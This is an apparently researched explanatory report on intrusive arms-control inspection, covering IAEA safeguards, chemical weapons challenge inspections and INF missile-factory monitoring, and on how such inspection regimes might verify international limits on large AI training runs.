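# Intrusive inspection with enforcement powers: arms control practice and its use for limits on AI training

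## What intrusive inspection is and why some agreements depend on it

Intrusive inspection means verifying an agreement by placing people or instruments inside a site, with access to things the owner would rather keep private. Some agreements add enforcement power, which is the authority to penalize a party that breaks the rules or turns inspectors away, or at least to reliably trigger a penalty. States have used intrusive inspection since the 1950s, mostly in nuclear, chemical and missile agreements, and some researchers now propose it for limits on training the most capable AI systems.

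Disagreement over inspection can hold up an agreement, as it did in early 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear weapons tests. Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. In a joint letter to the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, President Kennedy and Prime Minister Macmillan pointed out that the Western figure had already come down from about twenty, and that the remaining gap "should not be impossible to resolve" (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963).

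Instruments outside the country could detect a test in the atmosphere or under water, but an underground test shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. Seismologists could not always tell the two apart with the instruments of the time, so inspectors had to visit the site. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace the figure of twenty inspections to the idea of sampling a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. The Kennedy administration later regarded eight to ten as enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy would have considered six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspectors would work. Part of the American alarm rested on a mistake. The Air Force office that tracked foreign tests had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and its work was so secret that the error stayed hidden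 for years. The numbers had some scientific basis, though part of the science was wrong, but Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that each was ultimately a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet diplomats left two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. Moscow wanted to start with the quota and expected the rest to follow, while Kennedy and Macmillan would not settle on a number before they knew what an inspection would consist of.

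The Soviet Union resisted inspection because it feared spying. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev ruled out even a single inspection and, as Kimball and Boese (2003) recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, compared American assurances to those of a cat that promises to eat the mice in a room and leave the bacon. Burr and Montford quote his memoirs, in which he explained that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The treaty that the three governments signed on 5 August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, where a ban would have needed inspection.

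### Why rivals want to look inside

When two rivals agree to a limit, each does best by secretly breaking it while the other complies, and each knows that the other can reason the same way. A government that cannot detect violations therefore risks falling behind a rival that only pretends to comply, and its generals will raise that risk before it signs. Verification creates some chance that cheating will be exposed and gives compliant parties a way to prove their compliance.

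Verification does not have to provide certainty. When American officials discussed the test ban in 1959, the acting secretary of state, Christian Herter, said that President Eisenhower wanted only a reasonable level of deterrence. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the risk to the United States was greater without a treaty than with one. But Daley notes that verification cannot create an interest in restraint where the parties have none. A state that expects a lead to bring lasting dominance has little reason to sign an agreement that would slow it down or warn its rival.

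Inspection also carries risks for the state being inspected. Daley adopts the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation that arms control is so rare because the access that reassures one side can also show it weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis. Khrushchev's memoirs closely fit that explanation. States therefore try less intrusive methods first, and these are sometimes enough, as they were for nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

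The cheapest form of verification is self-reporting, which is weakest against a deliberate violator because the violator writes the report. In December 1960, Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, told parliament that the reactor under construction at Dimona was for research. The project also included a six-storey underground plant to extract plutonium for weapons, as Cohen and Burr (2025) describe in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*.

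A state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means, do not depend on the other side's honesty. They are good at finding large objects but poor at showing what happens indoors or underground. American intelligence had found the Dimona reactor by late 1960, and one report that December mentioned a plutonium separation plant. Yet from 1961 until at least 1967, American analysts assumed in their estimates that Israel had not yet decided whether to build such a plant.

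### Who does the inspecting

Most of the experience with inspection comes from two international organisations and a few treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept these checks, known as safeguards. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year in more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention and has around a hundred inspectors.

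Under the US-Soviet missile treaties, the two states inspected each other instead of relying on an organisation of this kind. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty Americans lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In a database of 33 agreements, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral ones used an institution's inspectors in nearly half of cases.

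The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no formal verification. Negotiators began work on a binding protocol in the 1990s, but the talks stopped in 2001. Members set up a working group in 2022 to try again, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates were still debating in August 2026 whether any verification arrangement could be legally binding. The group's last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026. CBW Events also credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading widely, so a treaty without inspectors can have some effect. But the convention did not stop the Soviet Union, a signatory, from secretly running a large weapons programme, which the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 (Scientific American, *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*).

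### From rule to penalty

An inspection regime has six linked parts. A rule defines what is forbidden, and each party declares its sites, equipment and activities. Inspectors have a right to enter sites, where they gather evidence. Somebody with authority uses the evidence to make a finding, and the finding leads to a penalty. Each of these parts has been missing or has failed in some real case.

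The 1963 test ban did not cover underground explosions, so the nuclear powers went on testing below ground for three more decades. Kennedy had won the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising an aggressive underground testing programme. The treaty did cut radioactive fallout, which was its main purpose, but inspectors could not have objected to the underground tests because the treaty had no rule against them.

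In 2011 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that rules on such cases, found Syria in breach for building a plutonium-producing reactor without reporting it. Routine inspectors visit the sites a state has declared, so they don't check the ones it leaves out.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments helped Russia convert Biopreparat, a network of laboratories in the old biological weapons programme, to civilian work. They had no right to enter the defence ministry's sites. *Nuclear blindness*, an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, lists among its open questions what happened to the work at those sites, which Western experts had been unable to visit.

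Access to a site does not guarantee that inspectors will find what is hidden there, either. American scientists visited Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969, and before each visit the staff spent weeks disguising parts of the site. In 1967 the visiting team reported, "There is no irradiated fuel reprocessing plant in existence or under construction". By then, according to Cohen and Burr, the hidden plant had been finished for about two years and was producing weapons-grade plutonium. The visitors were competent, but they saw what their hosts had prepared. Their confident report was arguably worse than none, because it gave credibility to a false story.

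The 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which killed scores of people, is the clearest example of a dispute that lacked an authoritative finding. The US government suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and its official news agency, Tass, answered the accusation with an article entitled "A Germ of Lying", cited by the National Security Archive. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* records that Soviet authorities refused to let independent scientists investigate. Nobody else had a mandate to rule on the evidence, and some American allies and independent experts thought the US case was weak. Yeltsin acknowledged thirteen years later that military researchers had caused the outbreak, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

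Finally, the moratorium on nuclear testing had no agreed penalty for breaking it. The three powers had observed it voluntarily from late 1958 while they negotiated. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, so no inspector was needed to establish that. Kennedy responded by ordering American tests to restart, which ended the moratorium without enforcing it. In 1962 the nuclear powers, which by then included France, carried out a record 178 tests.

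### Consent, right and the price of refusal

Inspection arrangements vary greatly in strength. In an audit by consent, the owner decides whether outsiders may visit, and usually how long they stay and what they see. The Dimona visits were of this type, even though Kennedy had pressed Israel hard to accept them. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, the Americans asked for two days in January 1965 and Israel allowed one. Such visits can still inform the visitor if the host has nothing to hide, but they are weak against a host that does.

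When inspectors have a right of entry, refusing to admit them is itself a violation. A state that has accepted IAEA safeguards, for example, is in breach if it bars inspectors from a site they are entitled to visit, whatever the site contains. But the breach has no consequences for the state until other states respond. Under the strongest arrangements, a refusal itself brings a penalty or keeps an existing one in place, as when the UN Security Council made relief from sanctions on Iraq after 1991 depend on disarmament that inspectors could verify.

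The consequences of refusing inspection matter because a violator can weigh them against the risk of being caught. Suppose a violator expects inspectors to find the breach with probability *p*, and would lose *F* if they did. Its expected loss from letting them in is *p* × *F*. If it would lose *R* by turning them away, a violator that considers only its losses will refuse whenever *R* is smaller than *p* × *F*. Better inspectors raise *p*, which makes refusal more attractive unless *R* also rises. Enforcement also depends on protecting secrets, because an honest owner will refuse if a visit would expose secrets worth more than *R*. Once honest owners refuse, refusal is no longer strong evidence of guilt.

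### The AI terms, and why limits aim at training

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers. Developers produce it by training, in which computers process huge quantities of text and other data and adjust the numbers until the model's output improves. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Both training and inference use accelerators, or AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic involved. Companies install thousands of them in data centres, buildings with the power supply, cooling and fast internal connections that the chips need to work together on one task.

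A training run is usually measured by the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, it takes. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in real training, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 29,000 chips for a hundred days. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 20 megawatts.

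These quantities are the main reason proposed limits so often take the form of a training threshold, an amount of computation above which a run must be declared, monitored or forgone. An algorithm can fit on a few pages and a finished model on a portable drive, but a large training run ties up expensive hardware for weeks. Daley calls such a run moderately transparent because data centres and their power sources are visible, and an agreement could require their operators to produce usage logs. A limit on training can also take effect before there is a model to copy or steal.

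Computation is still only a proxy for what people worry about, which is what a model can do. The amount needed for a given ability falls as methods improve. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. An inspector who finds 29,000 accelerators must also learn what they have been computing to determine whether there is a breach, and the owner would prefer to keep that private.

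Daley sketches how this chain might work in an imagined agreement between the United States and China. The rule would forbid any training run above a set size unless the developer declared it in advance and accepted monitoring. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with inventories of chips, and the parties would agree beforehand on what counted as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. If the evidence pointed to cheating, the secretariat would "request managed access", a visit with negotiated limits on what the inspectors see. This is much weaker than a right of entry, and Daley does not say what would happen if a party refused.

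## Who may enter, where, and at what notice

An agreement that gives inspectors a right of entry must also specify which places they may enter, what triggers a visit, who decides on it, how much warning the host gets, who the inspectors are and what the host may refuse. A restrictive term can make a generous one useless. Inspectors who can arrive on two hours' notice will learn little if they may enter only the rooms that the host has listed, and a right to go anywhere achieves little if the host has a week to remove evidence.

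### Routine inspection under IAEA safeguards

The safeguards that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires rest on a comprehensive agreement with each state, which covers all its nuclear material. The standard terms are in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, a model agreement from the early 1970s. The state begins by reporting its nuclear material. At first, inspectors may visit any location where that report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that the material is present. The agency calls these visits ad hoc inspections.

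Meanwhile the two sides negotiate a detailed annex. Once it exists, routine inspectors may go only to the accounting records and the "strategic points" it lists, not to an unlisted building next door. A strategic point is typically a place where the operator measures material as it enters or leaves a process. The agency studies the plant's design and picks points that together should provide enough information to account for the material.

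Most facilities get a week's notice. Plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and sealed stores of such material, get 24 hours. The notice lists the inspectors, the facilities and the dates. The agency may also carry out some routine inspections, chosen at random, without notice, though where practicable it tells the state in advance the general periods in which to expect them. The agreement also caps the total inspection effort. Each reactor's yearly allowance is a sixth of a man-year, or 50 working days for one inspector under the agreement's definitions.

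The host state can also refuse individual inspectors. The agency proposes each inspector by name, and the state has 30 days to accept or decline. The state can later have an accepted inspector removed from the list, and the model agreement does not require it to give a reason. Iran has refused to accept any American inspectors, according to the blog Soldier of the Pen (2025). A state that uses this power freely can shape the team that inspects it, though it cannot choose the replacements.

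### Special inspections

Routine inspection can only be as complete as the state's declaration, and Iraq's declaration was incomplete. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains that the IAEA used to look for undeclared production at declared facilities, particularly research reactors, but not for undeclared material elsewhere in a country. The discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991 exposed this flaw. Leslie Thorne, a veteran inspector, said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* that "the existing system was never designed to uncover the Iraqi situation."

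The agency's director general, Hans Blix, responded by proposing to use a power already in the model agreement. If the agency considers a state's information inadequate, even after hearing its explanations and making routine visits, it may seek a special inspection, which can go beyond the agreed strategic points. The procedure is slow and gives the host considerable influence over access. The agency must first consult the state and obtain the extra access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the question goes to dispute settlement, with a separate route when action is "essential and urgent". The agency normally gives notice of the visit during the consultations, so the host knows what the agency suspects before inspectors travel.

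By 2010 the agency had formally invoked this power twice, and the only special inspection that took place was one the host had requested. In 1992 Romania's new government asked for an inspection to clear up plutonium experiments that the Ceaușescu regime had never reported. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, the request came in May and the results in September, with little publicity. In 1993 the agency asked North Korea for access. North Korea refused, even though the Board of Governors had approved the inspection, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

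The Carnegie Endowment (2009) took the view that the refusal left the IAEA hesitant to request special inspections again, even when they were warranted. Herman Nackaerts, then head of inspections, tried to change that. In the Mail & Guardian's *UN nuclear agency mulls more ‘special inspections’* (2010), he called them "a normal tool" that the agency should use more often, and wanted a lower threshold for them. But after North Korea, it was hard for any government to see such a request as normal rather than as an accusation, and a refusal would leave the agency with a crisis and no access.

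### The Additional Protocol

The more lasting response to Iraq was the Model Additional Protocol, a second agreement that a state can add to the first. The Board approved it in May 1997. According to Iran Watch, its main aim was to provide assurance about "both declared and possible undeclared activities". States that accept it declare much more than their nuclear material. The list includes every building on a nuclear site, uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of items such as centrifuge rotor tubes, and general plans for the next ten years.

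Inspectors can then ask for what the Protocol calls complementary access. The text, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, gives them weaker rights the further they move from declared nuclear material:

| Place | Why inspectors may go | What they may do | If the state cannot provide access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a declared nuclear site | To assure themselves that nothing there is undeclared; no prior suspicion needed | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals | No alternative |
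| Other places the state has declared, such as a centrifuge workshop | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Look around, sample, measure radiation, examine production and shipping records | It must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means |
| Any other location the agency names | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples; look around and use instruments only if the samples settle nothing | It must make every reasonable effort at adjacent locations or by other means |

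The Protocol generally requires at least 24 hours' notice for access. The minimum is two hours, or less in exceptional cases, for places on a site where inspectors are already carrying out an inspection or checking the design. Popular accounts often miss this distinction and say the Protocol gives access to any suspect location at two hours' notice. Whichever notice period applies, the agency gives its reasons in writing, and visits take place in normal working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. If there is a question to resolve, the agency normally lets the state explain first, but it can skip that step when the delay would defeat the purpose.

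The biggest change may be that the agency selects the place and gives notice under its own authority, without a vote by the Board. It also does not have to allege a breach, because the purpose of access on a nuclear site is general assurance. But the Protocol forbids the agency to check the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically", a concession to states that feared a permanent search of their industry.

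Smaller provisions remove ways of stalling. A state that does not object to an inspector within three months has accepted that inspector. It must issue visas within a month of a request, and the visas must allow repeated entry for at least a year, so that a new visa application does not give it early warning of an inspection. The state can still ask for managed access to protect commercial or security secrets, provided the inspectors can reach a credible conclusion.

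The Protocol's main weakness is that states choose whether to join. At the end of 2025 it was in force for 144 states and for Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Twelve more states had signed it but not brought it into force, including Iran, which signed in December 2003. Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria had not signed. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers choose which measures to accept. US federal regulations (eCFR) allow inspectors to visit locations that the United States has declared, and other locations only if the US government agrees.

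A legal right to enter does not guarantee access in practice. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported in October that the IAEA had been unable to visit key Iranian facilities since the war of June 2025, although its head, Rafael Grossi, said Iran was legally obliged to grant access.

### A chemical weapons challenge, hour by hour

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives every member the right to request an inspection of "any facility or location" in another member's territory to clarify possible non-compliance, with no such gradation of places. *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Csilla Bertha, 2021) explains that the accuser need not be a victim of the suspected breach and that the accused has no right to refuse.

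In 2002, 28 experts from eight countries met in Washington to work through such a request using an invented case, described in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002). In the case, the United States suspects a fictional republic of making chemical weapons at an undeclared 700-acre industrial complex. The evidence is suggestive but thin. An American doctor has met a worker who talked of "gas warfare agents", two managers have argued on an intercepted call about a shortage of ingredients for a defence ministry order, and infrared images show unusual activity at night.

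A state that wants a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention submits a request to the director-general of the OPCW, who has an hour to acknowledge it. The request specifies the country to be inspected, the inspectors' point of entry, the type and size of the site, the suspected breach and the observer the requesting state will send. The requesting state can withhold the exact location at first, as long as the host receives it at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry.

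The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, now has until 7:45 that evening to stop the inspection. To do so, at least 31 members, three quarters of the council, must find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. The inspection therefore goes ahead if eleven members abstain, vote against blocking it or are absent. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the deliberations. In the scenario, the council meets at one o'clock, there are not enough votes to block the inspection, and the preparations continue.

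The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, requires at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council to vote for an on-site inspection, so 22 members can block one by abstaining. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote against it, so abstentions help the inspectors. The difference matters because many governments would rather not take sides in a dispute between powerful states.

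The convention leaves little time for politics, but the workshop found logistical and financial obstacles. The scenario called for 30 inspectors, but the two airlines flying from Amsterdam could each take only ten passengers per flight that week. The OPCW had no separate fund for challenge inspections, so carrying one out would have meant fewer routine visits. Earlier trial inspections had used teams of about ten, so nobody had tested the logistics at full scale.

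Once the team lands, it works to a timetable in Part X of the Verification Annex, which is set out in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The deadlines below are the latest that the rules permit for an undeclared site:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before landing | The host learns the location of the site |
| Landing | The inspectors present their mandate |
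| Hour 12 | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| Hour 24 | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another that encloses it |
| Hour 36 | The host has brought the team to the perimeter, where inspectors start watching the exits and may take samples |
| Hour 108 | Negotiations over the perimeter have ended and the host must give access inside it |
| Hour 192 | The inspection ends after at most 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
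| 72 hours after the team's return | The inspectors submit a preliminary report |

A host that uses every deadline can keep challenge inspectors out for five days after it learns where they are going, although Bertha describes the idea underlying these inspections as "any time, any place". The host does not have to record traffic leaving the site for the first 24 hours, and for up to 24 more it may do the recording itself. This timetable applies to undeclared sites, which challenge inspections are chiefly meant to reach. It is faster for declared facilities, where the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing. At a declared chemical plant, the briefing before access may take no more than three hours.

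These delays may be tolerable for chemical weapons, because a production plant is hard to move in five days and inspectors can sample air and soil from a band around the perimeter while they wait. They may also examine vehicles leaving the site, subject to managed access, but people and their private cars are exempt. This exemption would be a serious gap in an agreement on AI, since an employee could carry a finished model out on a portable drive.

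The rules on personnel protect both the accusing and the accused state. Neither state's citizens may serve on the inspection team. The accuser's observer can follow events from the perimeter, stay in touch with the accuser's embassy and make recommendations, but the host decides how far inside the observer may go. The host must also give the inspectors the greatest access it can, taking account of its constitutional rules on property and searches. If it withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

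### A right that nobody has used

No member had requested a challenge inspection by the time Bertha reviewed the record in 2021, and in 2026 Andersson Sundén and colleagues still described such inspections as an unused right. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, which Iran denied, and Cuba had accused the United States of breaches at its Guantánamo Bay base, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

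A formal request for an inspection exposes the accuser to more risk than an accusation in a speech. The accuser has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal an intelligence source. The accused state can retaliate by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's sites. The inspectors may also find nothing conclusive. Tucker thought them unlikely to discover a "smoking gun" such as filled munitions, and expected at best a pattern of anomalies. A guilty state could then present an ambiguous report as proof of its innocence.

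Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states tend not to make these requests when a great power backs the suspect. During the Syrian civil war, the UN and the OPCW also set up special investigations outside the convention's procedures, which made it easier for governments to avoid using the challenge mechanism.

Tucker reported that officials and analysts worried the right to request a challenge inspection would lose all credibility, and with it any deterrent effect, unless somebody used it soon. Bertha thinks delay makes the first use harder, because a longer wait will bring more attention and higher expectations to the first inspection, so a vague result would do more damage. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, however, told a disarmament conference in 2002 that challenge inspections served "both as a deterrent to would-be violators and as a fact-finding tool". On this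 view, the absence of inspections could mean that the deterrent is working.

The absence of challenge inspections could also mean that violators had stopped taking the threat seriously. A violator's risk depends on the chance that some government will request an inspection, multiplied by the chance that inspectors will then find the breach. The record suggests that the first chance is low, since even states that believed they knew of violations, and said so publicly, did not request inspections. The prospect of a challenge inspection evidently did not prevent the use of chemical weapons in Syria, which investigators established had happened on multiple occasions.

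The right probably still has some value. A state planning a secret plant cannot be sure that its rivals will never use it, and at least eight countries have taken the possibility seriously enough to hold trial inspections. Still, the pessimists have the better evidence, especially where the suspect has powerful allies. The problem seems to be that an inspection starts only after one government formally accuses another, since the access itself is broad and the vote favours the inspectors. This is why Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically under an AI treaty.

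### Bilateral quotas

The United States and the Soviet Union instead gave each other a fixed number of inspections a year, to use without giving a reason. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. These were in addition to the permanent teams at the factory gates in Votkinsk and Utah. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended the method to long-range weapons, with separate quotas for different kinds of visit. Its successor, New START, allowed 18 inspections a year, up to ten at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers and up to eight at places that held only non-deployed weapons.

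When each state has an annual quota of inspections, it can use one without accusing the other of cheating, and the host expects to make the same number of visits in return. Under the INF and New START treaties, inspectors chose among sites on agreed lists at short notice, so the host had to keep all of them in compliance. The quotas did not cover sites outside those lists, so states relied on satellites and spies to find secret missile stores. Quotas therefore serve a different purpose from challenge inspections, and an agreement meant to address hidden sites would need something like both.

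Quotas also depend on governments continuing to consent to inspections. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. It had been the last agreement that let American and Russian inspectors into each other's nuclear bases.

The two states are left mostly with national technical means, such as satellites and sensors, and these have lost legal protection as well. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count ten treaty clauses against interfering with the other side's technical means and seven bans on concealment, all in bilateral treaties. New START had rules of both kinds, which lapsed with it. A 1988 agreement commits the two states to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, but it gives no right to enter a site.

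### Who does the inspecting, in numbers

Whether rivals should inspect each other or leave inspection to an institution depends partly on precedent. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database that codes 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who used the database, count 33 agreements in it, while Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) count 31 from the same 99 mechanisms in *Who Watches?*.

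The parties use their own inspectors in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms and in 53% of the 38 multilateral ones. Bodies created by the treaty itself carry out inspections in another 26% of the multilateral mechanisms, and existing outside organisations do so in the remaining 21%. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Two states can organise mutual visits fairly easily, but doing so is harder for hundreds of pairs of states. An accused government also finds it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political.

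Institutions carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, the cases where suspicion is highest, although they run only 21% of all the mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters in adversarial cases. They also find that institutions tend to get access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other concentrate on particular items. That focus on items fits the missile treaties, under which inspectors often had to count a known type of weapon. Remote monitoring with cameras, seals and sensors is eight to nine times as common among institutions.

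These figures describe what negotiators wrote into treaties, not what inspectors later did. A challenge provision counts the same whether states have used it often or never. The sample is also small, with thirteen agreements, all at least a decade old. The data are good grounds for expecting two rivals to want their own people on site and a large group of states to consider an institution, but they don't measure which arrangement catches more cheating.

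## What inspectors do on site and how secrets are protected

The operator of a nuclear or chemical plant records what came in, what the plant made and what left. Most of an inspector's work on site is checking whether those figures agree with each other and with what is physically there. The OPCW's version of this check is called a mass balance, and the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* explains it to firms that may be inspected. If a plant began the year with 40 tonnes of a chemical, made 100, sold 90 and lost 5 as waste, it should have 45 tonnes in store. If inspectors find 38, the company has to explain the seven-tonne difference.

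A balance that closes shows that the declared material is where it should be, within measurement error. But an operator who records neither the ingredients nor the product of a secret batch still has a balance that closes, so inspectors also ask for invoices, import papers and delivery notes, which are harder to falsify consistently.

### Seals, samples and questions

Seals and cameras keep a count valid between visits. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a tutorial from an American non-profit, gives the examples of cameras in spent fuel stores and tamper-evident seals on reactor components. If the seal is intact and the recording shows nothing unusual, inspectors need not count everything again. But a seal cannot correct a mistaken first count or prevent tampering. As Kelly (2026) reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, Rafael Grossi's first aim on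 returning to Iran was to check whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any material was missing. Before the conflict, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. A broken seal would not show whether somebody had moved the material or an explosion had damaged the container.

In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). For 2023 the IAEA reported 3,136 verifications and 14,302 days in the field, or about four and a half days per verification. If its 1,376 cameras all ran throughout that year, together they recorded about 35 days for every day staff spent in the field. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*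 (2025), the agency has also approved the routine transmission of data from reactors in the United Arab Emirates, which lets staff check equipment without travelling.

Sampling can uncover activity that an operator left out of the records. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories examine the particles on the cloths. In 2019 and 2020 the IAEA took samples at three undeclared places in Iran, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, and found man-made uranium particles at each. Iran gave no technically credible explanation and tried to clean the locations. The particles proved that uranium had been there, but they alone could not show who had brought it or why. A clean sample is weaker evidence, because the inspectors may have wiped the wrong surface. Computing leaves no comparable particles, so inspectors of AI training would depend much more on records made at the time.

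Interviews help inspectors interpret what they find. At a chemical plant, they question managers and laboratory staff as they walk round, and compare the answers with the documents. They can follow up any contradictions, but staff may have rehearsed a consistent story. The host's officials usually accompany the team, which discourages candour. Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes their discovery to the chance defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law after a family dispute.

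### Thirteen years at the factory gate

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the resident INF inspectors at Votkinsk and at its American counterpart in Magna, Utah, had the right to watch the gates day and night and to patrol the perimeter, but could not enter either plant. The first teams, 24 Americans at Votkinsk and 21 Soviets at Magna, arrived on 2 July 1988.

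Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long in the SS-25, so American inspectors needed to detect a difference of 20 centimetres inside a closed canister.

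The treaty allowed inspectors to weigh, measure and scan any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile. The American X-ray system, CargoScan, measured the length and diameter of the second stage. Eight times a year, inspectors could also choose a missile and have its canister opened to check that the Soviets had not put an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister.

The work at Magna was simpler. The plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, a banned American missile, and 400 to 500 vehicles passed through it each week. The Americans had to declare any vehicle big enough to carry a Pershing II first stage. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet inspectors then checked the cargo with a tape and a measuring rod. The limits were 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter. In December 1989, the two governments lowered the length limit to 3.25 metres.

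Gate monitoring could give good evidence that no complete SS-20 was leaving Votkinsk, but it could not show what workers were doing inside, whether another factory was making the missile, or whether the army had hidden some before the inspectors came. The monitoring also restricted the inspectors' lives. An American nurse's letter, reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes 30 people confined to about two and a half acres, who had to request an outing a day in advance and always had an escort.

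The worst dispute concerned CargoScan, the X-ray machine, which was not ready until January 1990, a year and a half after the inspectors arrived. In late February Soviet officials objected to the storage of its magnetic tapes, the joint operating procedures and the radiation safety rules. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. Both sides agreed to keep it in a building in the American compound, under constant watch, while their governments talked.

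On 9 March the Soviets removed the railcar. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, declared that they had denied a treaty right. He had photographs taken and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. Two more missiles left that day after manual inspection but without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and a joint team of experts spent five days at the plant. By the end of March the scanner was in use under modified procedures.

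When the scanner was unavailable, the inspectors could still check one of the three missiles because they had the right to open canisters. They could not stop the other two, and the remedy came from the two governments. The Moscow Times (2015) recounts that opponents of the treaty in Washington, such as Senator Jesse Helms, had already used the scanner's delay as evidence that peace was not verifiable. A technical delay can therefore do political damage even when nobody has found a violation.

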